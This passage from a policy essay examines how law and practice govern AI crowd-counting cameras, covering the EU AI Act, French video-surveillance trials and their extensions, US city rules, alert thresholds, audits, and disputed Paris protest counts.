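The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate, but this doesn't help with a bad count. If the software reports 460 people when 540 are present, the error is about the crowd rather than any individual, so nobody in the crowd can demand a correction. The impact assessment that the GDPR requires before large-scale monitoring of a public area is more useful, because an organisation could use it to record its alert threshold and measured counting error, although the GDPR doesn't specifically require either.

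### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act bases most of its requirements on a system's purpose. Its list of high-risk uses includes remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance, and several police uses, such as assessing the risk that someone will commit a crime. It also includes safety components used in managing road traffic and supplying water, gas, heating and electricity. Estimating how many people are in a square or a station concourse is not on the list.

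A counter could still be high-risk in special cases. One example might be software that closes a road to traffic when a crowd spills onto it. Another is a counter that is a safety component of a product such as a cable car, if an outside body must assess that product before sale.

This is odd from a safety standpoint, because a counter that misses a deadly crush can do more harm than many of the listed systems. The list mainly covers decisions about individuals and certain kinds of infrastructure, and counting a crowd in a public square falls into neither category.

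For high-risk systems, Article 13 requires the supplier to state in the instructions the expected accuracy, how it was measured, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Article 15 requires the system to have an appropriate level of accuracy throughout its life and the supplier to declare the accuracy figures in the instructions.

Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article names automation bias and requires suppliers to enable these people to remain aware of it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority.

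None of the three articles expressly requires an error range with each output. Article 13 has a general requirement that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately, and a lawyer could argue that a bare count fails this test if its error varies widely from frame to frame. But the same article lists accuracy among the things the instructions must cover, which suggests that stating it in the manual is enough.

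Uncertainty figures in a manual are a poor substitute for showing the uncertainty on the gate operator's screen. Suppose the manual correctly gives a standard deviation of 40 people by day and 80 at dusk. Under the decision rule used earlier, the gate should stay open by day and close at dusk when the estimate is 400. An operator who sees only "400" must remember the manual, judge whether it is dark enough for the second figure, and work out whether to close the gate. Software that displays the range or the resulting probability removes all three steps.

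Under the original Act, these requirements would have applied to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to move the date to 2 December 2027. On that timetable, Articles 13 to 15 do not yet bind suppliers as of December 2026. The Act's bans, which have applied since February 2025, cover most live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack.

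The postponement does not affect systems that only count people, because these articles impose no duties for them on either date. A buyer can write equivalent duties into the contract and go further by requiring a calibrated range with every count.

### The French law and its output rule

France's law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympics set up the trial described earlier. It bans facial recognition, any other processing of biometric data, and automatic links between the software and other files of personal data. According to Dumont and de La Gontrie, only the State can choose the software, and a prefect, the State's local representative, must authorise each use in advance.

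The law also limits the software's output to an alert that indicates only the event it was programmed to detect. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, reproduces the law's wording.

Read literally, this excludes an error range and even the estimated number of people. The short alerts in the 2024 trial, which contained no count, fit that reading. On a more generous reading, a range is part of indicating an excessive density. This reading would also support the permanent human control the same article requires. Parliament could settle the question by adding a sentence that allows the software to display its estimate and the likely error.

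The literal reading helps protect civil liberties, because software that can report nothing else is harder to put to new uses. It also seems to rule out software that closes gates or changes a scoreboard by itself. But it prevents operators from getting information that doesn't identify anyone.

### From an Olympic trial to 2030

Parliament has extended the trial twice, and neither extension changed the rule on output.

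| Date | Event | Trial allowed until |
|---|---|---|
| 19 May 2023 | Law for the 2024 Games | 31 March 2025 |
| 24 April 2025 | Constitutional Council rejects an extension | Already expired |
| 20 March 2026 | Law for the 2030 Winter Games | 31 December 2027 |
| July 2026 | Parliament adopts the "RIPOST" law on public order | 31 December 2030 |

The rejected extension was part of a law on transport security. The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, found that the extension was unrelated to the original bill, as the digital-rights association La Quadrature du Net (2025) notes in a submission on a later law. The decision therefore did not settle whether a longer trial would be acceptable.

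The law for the 2030 Games allowed the trial only until the end of 2027, more than two years before the Games. Riotton (2025), the member of parliament who examined the bill's security chapter, explains in *Document faisant état de l'avancement des travaux* that the constitution permits experimental rules only for a limited time. She accepted this reason but thought the dates made the trial seem unconnected with the Games. She wanted tests in the Alps, where some events take place in large open spaces.

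Four months after that law, parliament extended the trial again and widened it. The government set out its reasons in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n°907* (2026). The software can now cover events other than sporting, recreational or cultural ones, such as international summits. It can also cover buildings and places open to the public that face a particular risk of terrorism or serious violence, such as tourist sites. The interior minister sets the list of these places.

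La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) warns that authorisations of up to three months, renewable for as long as the threat lasts, could make the surveillance almost permanent. The text that the Sénat, the upper house, published in July goes further. It applies the three-month limit to places at risk because of exceptional circumstances, but where the risk is permanent, the authorisation lasts as long as the camera permit. The authorities must suspend the authorisation once the conditions no longer hold, but they are unlikely to do so soon at a place they have classed as permanently at risk.

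The March law required a committee with an independent chair to submit an evaluation report on the trial by 30 September 2027, according to the text that the Sénat adopted in February. The July law expanded the trial without waiting for the report and moved the report's deadline to 2030, three months before the trial ends.

The government argues that it will learn more by testing the software more often and in more varied situations. This is a fair response to the 2024 results, which came mostly from short events with exceptional numbers of police. The safety case for counting people is also stronger than the case for most of the other detections, because crowd crushes kill people, nobody can watch every camera, and software can detect a dense crowd without identifying or judging anyone.

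La Quadrature du Net calls the repeated extensions a strategy of small steps that prevents a real public debate. The dates in the table are consistent with this but don't prove that anyone planned the sequence. The human rights league (LDH) also objected, in *Projet de loi « Jeux olympiques et paralympiques 2030 »* (2025), that the security chapter of the Games bill seriously violated fundamental freedoms.

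Parliament could partly answer both objections by treating the eight types of detection separately. Alerts for excessive density and for abandoned objects raise different privacy questions and performed very differently in the trial, but the same law extends them together. A permanent law covering only density alerts, with a published accuracy test, would be easier to defend than another extension of all eight.

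### Dallas and Austin

In February 2026, the city council in Dallas, Texas, approved a $4.6 million agreement to replace police cameras with Verkada equipment, according to the Dallas Observer's *Dallas police expand AI camera presence, say they won’t use facial recognition*. The cameras come with crowd detection and facial recognition. About 431 were active when the Observer reported, and police had used the new system to monitor crowds waiting for football teams at hotels during the World Cup.

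A police sergeant told the Observer that the department does not use facial recognition and has no plans to. Turning it on would require a review by the council's public safety committee and a vote of the full council, and an audit would easily reveal the change. Officers can already search the footage by clothing, gender, appearance and items such as backpacks, which may be enough to follow someone across several cameras without facial recognition.

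These are real safeguards, but a later council could vote differently. The department has changed its plans before. In May 2024, it intended to use facial recognition in some investigations, according to Axios' *Dallas Police Department to try facial recognition software* (2024). Nick Hudson of the American Civil Liberties Union of Texas told the Observer that without a binding public commitment, residents have no guarantee that the feature will stay off.

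The safeguards that police described cover identification, data sharing and access, but none sets an accuracy standard for crowd detection. The department also told the Observer that the system had produced successes but that it could not yet log them, so the council will have difficulty judging whether the cameras work.

A state law can have more force. In February, Houlton, a small town in Maine, ended its agreement for Verkada technology as part of a settlement with residents who were concerned that the technology violated the state's strict limits on facial recognition.

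Austin, also in Texas, has considered a rule that would probably cover crowd counters even if they could not recognise anyone. The draft (City of Austin, 2026) defines surveillance technology to include systems that analyse data to monitor people or locations in public spaces, and the definition covers information that can be associated with a group as well as an individual. The advantage of this approach is that a city examines the system before anyone proposes adding identification.

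### Who sets the threshold

Changing an alert threshold changes how much danger an organisation accepts. In the gate example, if a supervisor who is tired of alerts raises the threshold from 433 people to 500, the software sends an alert only when the risk of overcrowding reaches 50%, instead of 4.8%.

Whoever is legally responsible for the crowd's safety should therefore make the decision, not the technician who enters the number. To decide, they need the supplier to state how large the error is at that camera.

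Under French law, the prefect's authorisation must name the event or place, the reasons and the duration, but it need not state a threshold. In the 2024 trial, an interior ministry official had to supervise the set-up at all times. The organisations found this restrictive, and Dumont and de La Gontrie recommend giving them more freedom to choose and adjust the software.

Local staff know their sites better, and thresholds often need changing during an event. But people who receive too many alerts have a reason to raise the threshold, and nobody outside the control room would notice. A sensible compromise would let staff change thresholds immediately but require a second person to approve any increase within the hour. The record should contain the old and new values, the time, the reason and the names of both people.

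A threshold can also turn a safety tool into a policing tool. In its brochure on algorithmic video surveillance, La Quadrature du Net describes software that detects people gathering in front of building entrances, and argues that it targets young people from working-class neighbourhoods who have few private places to meet. Such an alert needs only a count and a low threshold, not facial recognition. The same counting model could trigger an alert for four people near a door or for a dangerous crowd.

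A published minimum density would help prevent this. If the rules allowed crowd alerts only above, say, three people per square metre, an organisation could still choose a cautious threshold for a narrow passage but could not use the software against small groups. The minimum would need a margin for counting errors, since the software might undercount a dense crowd.

### Who answers for a doubtful count

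The French law keeps the software under permanent human control and prohibits decisions about individuals based on an alert alone, but it does not make clear what the person deciding needs to know. The 2030 Games law usefully requires staff training to cover civil liberties and ethics, but it does not mention error rates or automation bias.

La Quadrature du Net argues that human control is a weak safeguard because officers trust the software too much and can use it as an alibi for intervening. The experiments described earlier support the point about trust, since people accepted a good deal of wrong advice. Conversely, an organisation can blame the operator for failing to check a count, even if the screen gave no reason to doubt it.

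Investigators can judge both kinds of excuse only if they know what the operator saw, so the software should log the estimate, the range, the threshold and the operator's response. French law requires a record of alerts, but a crowd that the software misses produces no alert. Logging an estimate for each zone every minute would cover these cases. That would produce 1,440 numbers per zone a day, and in a busy place none of them would normally be personal data.

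An investigator could use such a log to divide responsibility among the supplier, venue and operator, as suggested earlier. If the true count was 540 and the software displayed "400, likely range 380 to 420", the supplier should explain the false precision. If the software gave a correct 16% risk but the venue's rule was to wait for 50%, the venue should answer for the rule. The operator is at fault if the rule clearly required closing the gate and there was time to do so, but the operator did not. Where the State has chosen the software and supervised the set-up, as in France, it shares responsibility for both.

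New EU product liability rules will make it easier to claim compensation from suppliers. The rules treat software as a product and apply to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to prove negligence, but must still show that a defect caused the injury. Courts consider the supplier's instructions and warnings when they decide whether a product is defective, and can presume a defect if the supplier refuses to disclose relevant evidence.

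These rules could encourage suppliers to disclose uncertainty, but not always in a useful form. To protect itself in court, a supplier could display "0 to 2,000 people" on every frame or fill the manual with warnings. A contract should therefore set a maximum width for the range as well as a minimum reliability.

### Keeping counting cameras from identifying people

The city police in Toulouse, which has 710 cameras and 43 operators, tested video analysis software from the company Orasio. *Vidéosurveillance algorithmique* (Jusquiame, 2026) quotes an Orasio co-founder who said on television in 2025 that the company was technologically ready to find a person live from a photograph if the law allowed it. If a supplier already has the technology, a city that wants to add identification may need only a change in the law and a software update.

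Other proposals would extend the permitted uses to new places or behaviours. A bill in the Assemblée nationale would allow software to detect possible theft, subject to the GDPR and with advance notice to the public. La Quadrature du Net reports that an attempt to add similar rules for supermarkets to the July law failed. It also reports that many shops use such software anyway, although the CNIL and France's highest administrative court have found it illegal.

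A 2026 amendment in the Assemblée nationale proposed banning the software at political and trade union gatherings because of its effects on fundamental freedoms. A complete ban would also remove crowd-safety alerts from some of a city's largest crowds. Allowing only density alerts would protect people against a crush with less risk of singling out individuals. Some demonstrators would still object to any automatic analysis, and people being filmed cannot tell which functions are running.

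The AI Act offers some protection, because an organisation that changes the purpose of a low-risk system so that it becomes high-risk takes on a supplier's legal duties. Once the requirements apply, a venue that added face matching to its people counter would therefore become responsible for the system's documentation and accuracy. This rule makes such a change more expensive but does not forbid it.

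Equipment that cannot identify people is a stronger safeguard than a promise not to use an identification feature. The 2014 edition of IEC 62676-4, an international standard for CCTV, recommends about 250 pixels per metre for identifying a stranger and 25 for detecting that someone is present. A head about 15 centimetres wide is roughly 38 pixels across at the higher resolution and 4 at the lower. A dedicated counting camera can use the lower resolution, but its counts may be less accurate and an operator has less detail for checking them.

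Reducing the resolution only for the software gives much less protection if the camera still records a sharp picture, as in the French trial, which used existing cameras. There, protection has to come from the law, the contract and checks on how people use the footage.

### Who audits

Yusaku Fujii, a professor at Gunma University in Japan, has proposed a way to make such checks on streets with enough cameras to follow people continuously. Zorz (2026) describes the plan in *Who watches the AI watching your street?* Each municipality would run its AI behind a firewall managed by an independent body called the Recorder. Before any result left the system, the municipality would have to declare what the result was for and which cameras and times it covered. The Recorder would check the declaration against the legal rules and enter its decision in a tamper-resistant log.

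The Recorder cannot see the footage or the results, which protects privacy but prevents it from detecting false declarations. An official could claim to be looking for a missing child and use the footage for something else. Unannounced audits would compare a sample of declarations with what the municipality released. Violations could lead to administrative or criminal penalties and public disclosure.

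Fujii doesn't set a particular audit rate or penalty, but says that the expected cost of misuse must exceed its expected benefit. In symbols, if auditors check a share a of releases and detect a false declaration with probability d, the penalty has to satisfy

a × d × penalty > benefit of one misuse

Suppose one misuse is worth €1,000 and auditors check one release in 200. To deter misuse, the penalty must be above €200,000 if auditors always recognise a false declaration, and above €400,000 if they recognise half. Few individual officials could pay that, so the audits would have to be more frequent or the other consequences serious. Repeated misuse is riskier, because someone who makes 100 false declarations has about a 39% chance of having at least one checked.

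Fujii acknowledges that a person who bypasses the firewall leaves no record, that the organisations under supervision could gain influence over the Recorder, and that the system would enforce even a discriminatory rule. Fujii suggests that a judicial institution, or a body between the courts and the administration, could act as the Recorder, with several parties overseeing it.

For counting cameras, the plan could show whether a system that officially releases only density figures has also released faces, but not whether the figures are right. For example, the declaration "crowd density, cameras 3 to 7" can be true even if the count misses a third of the people.

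France's inspections were similarly limited to legal checks, which a system could pass and still miss a dangerous crowd. The CNIL carried out six checks during the Olympic period and three afterwards, covering legal compliance, information for the public, impact assessments and data security. It told the senators that the systems were generally used as the law intended. The evaluation committee, which looked at performance, also found one procedural breach, the publication of a Paris police authorisation five days after use began.

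Accuracy needs a separate spot audit. An auditor could pick 100 random frames from different days, have people count them by hand, and compare the results with the software's 90% ranges. Suppose the system fails if more than 15 hand counts fall outside those ranges. A well-calibrated system would fail about 4% of the time, while one whose ranges contain the true count only 80% of the time would fail about 87%. As with calibration, the auditor would need a separate sample from busy periods.

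This audit conflicts with the deletion of images, since nobody can recount a deleted frame. According to the CNIL, the rules of the French trial allowed recordings of alerts to be kept for a year, but those recordings do not cover crowds the system missed. Ordinary French CCTV recordings are kept for up to a month, so the auditor could sample those before they are deleted.

A venue that deletes every frame could save one at random each hour, encrypt it so that only the auditor can open it, and delete it after the auditor has counted the people in it by hand. At 25 frames per second, that is one frame in 90,000. The venue would then be storing personal data and would have to tell visitors.

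## Crowd figures given to the public

Crowd counts also reach people who never see the video. Newspapers treat the size of a protest as a measure of its support, and governments publish attendance at festivals and pilgrimages. Readers can't check another camera, so they depend on the publisher to explain what the number covers and how far off it may be. This explanation matters in France, for example, where several bodies often count the same protest march.

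### Three figures for one march

On 31 January 2023, people marched through Paris against a plan to raise the retirement age from 62 to 64. The CGT, a trade union, announced 500,000 marchers, the police 87,000 and the research firm Occurrence 55,000, according to Espansione TV's *Parigi guerra di cifre sul corteo fra 500 000 e 55 000* (2023).

The firm Occurrence counts demonstrators for French media. The news agency AFP and about 20 media groups first used its counts in March 2018, according to GXpress' *AFP French media groups up for the count*. *Compter les manifestants* (Adary, Didier and Previeux, 2021), an interview with the firm's founder Assaël Adary, describes the method. Staff place a sensor high up, often in a hotel window, to cover the whole boulevard and its pavements. Software recognises human outlines and counts everyone who crosses the observed strip. A person supervises the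 software because smoke, a passing balloon or a sudden crowd movement can disrupt the count.

Adary gives a margin of error of plus or minus 3%, or 1,650 people in a crowd of 55,000. Even a margin ten times as wide would not include the police figure.

The Paris police count marchers by eye. Muller (2015), a retired official of the French statistics institute who served on a commission that examined the method, explains the steps. Two teams watch from raised positions and count in groups of a fixed size. The police take the higher count, and the head of intelligence adds about 10% for people the teams probably missed. A different team later recounts the march from video.

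If the police still added 10% in 2023, their count before the correction was about 79,000, which is 44% more than Occurrence's, so the correction explains only part of the gap. Taking the higher of two counts also raises the result slightly. If each team's error has a standard deviation of 5%, the higher count is on average 2.8% above the true number.

The unions' figures are harder to assess. Muller's commission met two unions, the CFDT and FO, and concluded that they no longer had a real counting method. The unions believed they could predict how many members they would bring. The CGT did not accept the commission's invitation.

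The CGT's Paris figures also differ from the official ones by a fairly constant factor. The table's figures come from The Irish Times' *France hit by second day of protests against Macron’s pension reform* (2023), EconoTimes' *Interior Ministry Estimates 110,000 at Paris March Before Clashes* (2026) and Actu Alt Plus' *Combien de manifestants le 5 novembre ?* (2026).

| Protest | CGT | Police or interior ministry | Ratio |
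|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Paris, 19 January 2023 | 400,000 | 80,000 | 5.0 |
| Paris, 31 January 2023 | 500,000 | 87,000 | 5.7 |
| Paris, 5 November 2026 | 350,000 | 65,000 | 5.4 |
| All France, 31 January 2023 | 2,800,000 | 1,272,000 | 2.2 |
| All France, 24 October 2026 | nearly 800,000 | 410,000 | 2.0 |
| All France, 5 November 2026 | 1,573,000 | 575,000 | 2.7 |

Random counting errors would make the Paris ratio fluctuate. A ratio that stays between 5 and 6 suggests that at least one side is consistently wrong or is counting something different. Both sides can still agree on a trend. In January 2023, both reported that the second march was larger than the first.

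A rough calculation makes 500,000 look very high. If marchers fill a 30-metre-wide boulevard at one person per square metre and walk half a metre per second, 15 people pass each second, or 54,000 an hour. At that rate, 500,000 people would take more than nine hours to pass, 87,000 about 97 minutes and 55,000 about an hour. Doubling the density or adding a second route halves these times. Journalists could check any march this way if they recorded when its head and tail passed one point.

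Some newspapers publish the average of the competing figures instead. Muller accepts averaging when one figure is up to twice the other, but considers it meaningless when one is three or four times the other. For the January march, the average of the CGT and police figures is 293,500, which neither count supports.

### Where the line is, and when the count stops

Occurrence's 3% comes from a march it filmed in full. Staff and journalists recounted the people on the film by hand, frame by frame, which took about eight hours for a two-and-a-half-hour march. The firm also tested the sensor at marathons and half-marathons, where race numbers show how many people started. These are sensible tests, but they only measure how well the sensor counts people who cross its line, so they leave out marchers who never do. Adary also attaches no probability to the 3%, so a reader can't tell whether it is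 meant to hold for most marches or nearly all.

The position of the line can matter far more. If 100,000 people each walk half of a route, joining at random points in its first half, a perfect sensor at the midpoint counts all of them. The same sensor would count 50,000 if placed a quarter of the way along the route, and only 20,000 if placed nine-tenths of the way along. Real marches are less extreme, but people do join late and leave early.

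The route on 31 January may have made this worse. Organisers had to split the procession to keep it from getting stuck at its starting point, the Place d'Italie, according to ZNetwork's *France the showdown to make Macron give in plus statement by Intersyndicale*, a left-wing account that supports the protests. If Occurrence counted only a branch with two-thirds of the marchers, its figure of 55,000 would imply 82,500 in total, close to the police figure. Neither the headline numbers nor a 3% margin would show whether this happened.

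A second counting line gives the best evidence of how much a crowd count depends on the line chosen. Occurrence sometimes used two, but Adary says it increasingly kept only one, partly to avoid a dilemma if the two results differed. Keeping one makes the published number easier to defend but discards that evidence. Muller instead recommends more observation points for larger or more complicated marches, though he warns that the difference between their counts captures only part of the uncertainty.

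Counters also have to decide who is a protester. Rolland, writing in the French mathematics magazine *Tangente*, asks whether to count someone who stays for ten minutes, someone who waves a placard from the pavement and someone caught in the crowd on the way home. Occurrence counts all three if they cross its line, along with journalists and plain-clothes police. It counts a parent carrying a child on their shoulders as one person. A union that counts everyone who turned up anywhere along the route could get a higher figure without either side making an error, although this alone could hardly explain a ninefold difference.

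The time of the count caused a similar dispute after a march on 13 January 2013. The police announced 340,000 people at 5 pm. In *Question écrite n° 16713*, a question to the government, the member of parliament Genevard objected that not everyone had marched by then, and that the Champ de Mars, where the processions met, could alone hold at least 750,000. The capacity of a square doesn't show how many people stood in it, but the first objection is reasonable. The ministry defended its method as precise and rigorous in a reply published by the Assemblée nationale. Officers at two raised points work out how many people are in a row, then click a hand counter as each row passes. However rigorous, this method leaves out anyone who passes after the police announce the figure.

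Early figures can be too high as well. On 5 November 2026, the ministry reported nearly 600,000 protesters across France at 5 pm and 575,000 in its final count at 7.30 pm, according to Actu Alt Plus. The ministry had described the first number as provisional, but people can easily leave that out when they share a headline.

### Ranges that mean different things

The Paris police already forecast turnout as a range before a march. Intelligence officers expected 30,000 to 60,000 people in Paris on 14 November 2026, according to RTL's *Manifestations du 14 novembre à Paris* (2026). Muller reports that such forecasts usually predict the later count fairly well. But after the march, when the police know more, they publish a single number.

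Press reports can also produce a range by putting two rival counts side by side. L'Internaute's *Manifestations du 31 octobre* (2026) reported that between 320,000 and 500,000 people had protested across France. A reader could take this range for one counter's margin of error or for the gap between two separate counts. The difference matters because the actual number may well lie outside two rival counts if both sides missed the same people.

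Muller recommends that the figure given after the live count be a range wide enough to cover uncertainty that the two observation points don't reveal. After the video recount, he would accept a single number, presented as an order of magnitude.

### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A police force or research firm might fear that giving a range would make it look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this concern in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Some statements gave a numerical range, and others said in words that the true figure could be higher or lower.

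People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and in its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the statement was verbal. Verbal statements may have lowered trust more because "somewhat higher or lower" sets no limit on the error, so a reader may imagine one of any size. A publisher who wants to be open about a crowd count should therefore write "52,000 to 58,000" rather than "about 55,000, though this is uncertain".

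None of these experiments tested a protest count published alongside two rival figures. In that situation, people might read a narrow range as a claim to have settled the dispute, and each side might cite whichever end of a wide range it prefers. Researchers could test this by showing people the same count with and without a range, and varying whether it is attributed to the police, a union or an independent firm.

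Such an experiment would need to measure trust in the number separately from trust in the publisher, because critics of Occurrence often attack the firm itself, and stating a margin of error does not address an accusation of political bias. In January 2023 the firm counted 14,000 people at a march that press reports put at over 150,000. The left-wing politician Jean-Luc Mélenchon called the firm "macronist", according to NE Herald's *Over 150,000 people take part in Paris protest against planned pension reform*.

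Initiative communiste's *Comptage des manifestants par « occurence »*, a hostile article from a communist group, complains that some of the counting firm's clients oppose the protesters, and that union organisers cannot watch the count as candidates can at an election. The second complaint would be easy to remedy by admitting outside observers. According to Muller, the Paris police let journalists and organisers visit their counting points or attend the video recount, although few seem to have taken much interest. Such access may be necessary for trust, but it has not ended the dispute over crowd figures.

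Muller's commission found no sign of political pressure on the police count. But it examined only a few marches, and the police chief had chosen its members. A joint count, under rules the unions and police agree on beforehand, would probably persuade more people than another expert report. Two unions told the commission they would consider a joint count if the others did the same.

### Attitudes to the cameras themselves

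People may accept a crowd figure and still object to the camera that produced it. Surveys usually ask about facial recognition, and the answers are a poor guide to opinions on anonymous counting. In a November 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 10,260 US adults, 46% thought widespread police use of facial recognition would be a good idea for society, 27% thought it would be a bad idea, and 27% were unsure.

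These answers are five years old and concern identification. Support for counting could be higher, because counting identifies nobody, or lower among protesters who expect the police to use the same camera for something else. A useful survey would describe one camera in one place and vary only whether the software counts people, sends an alert about crowding, or matches faces. It would also include separate questions about protests and railway stations, since someone who welcomes a crowd alarm on a platform may not want any software analysing a political march.

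Even a large majority in favour would not amount to consent. A survey shows what people think of a policy, usually from a short description, and can help a parliament decide whether to allow it. Consent is one person's agreement to a particular use, given with a real chance to refuse. The 27% who object still have to walk past the same cameras. Walking past a sign does not show agreement either, if the only alternative is to stay away from the march.

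### What to publish with a crowd figure

A publisher can avoid much of the confusion by stating exactly which people the number covers. Others can check a claim such as "55,000 people crossed a line on this boulevard between 2 pm and 6 pm". "55,000 people protested" also covers those who took another street or left early, so it needs a wider range. For a multi-day festival or pilgrimage, the publisher should also state whether someone who comes three times counts once or three times.

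Two counting lines and a short survey would give a better estimate of the total. Suppose sensors count 55,000 people at the first line and 48,000 at the second. Depending on how many people crossed both, between 55,000 and 103,000 different people took part. Staff could ask 400 randomly chosen people at the second line whether they had also passed the first. If 80% say yes, the estimate is

55,000 + 20% × 48,000 = 64,600

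The survey adds a 95% margin of about 1,900 people. If the sensors' 3% is also a 95% margin and affects both lines in the same way, the combined margin is about 2,700. The publisher could then write:

"Between 1 pm and 7 pm, 62,000 to 67,000 people (95% range) crossed at least one of two lines, one at the start of the route and one near the end. Sensors counted them, and a survey of 400 marchers corrected for people who crossed both lines. The count includes bystanders and leaves out anyone who crossed neither line. Two observers, one chosen by the organisers and one by the police, recounted a random tenth of the video."

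The recount takes time, so the first announcement should include a wider range and the time the final figure is due. If the recount changes the result, the publisher should keep both figures online so that readers can see how reliable its first announcements usually are.
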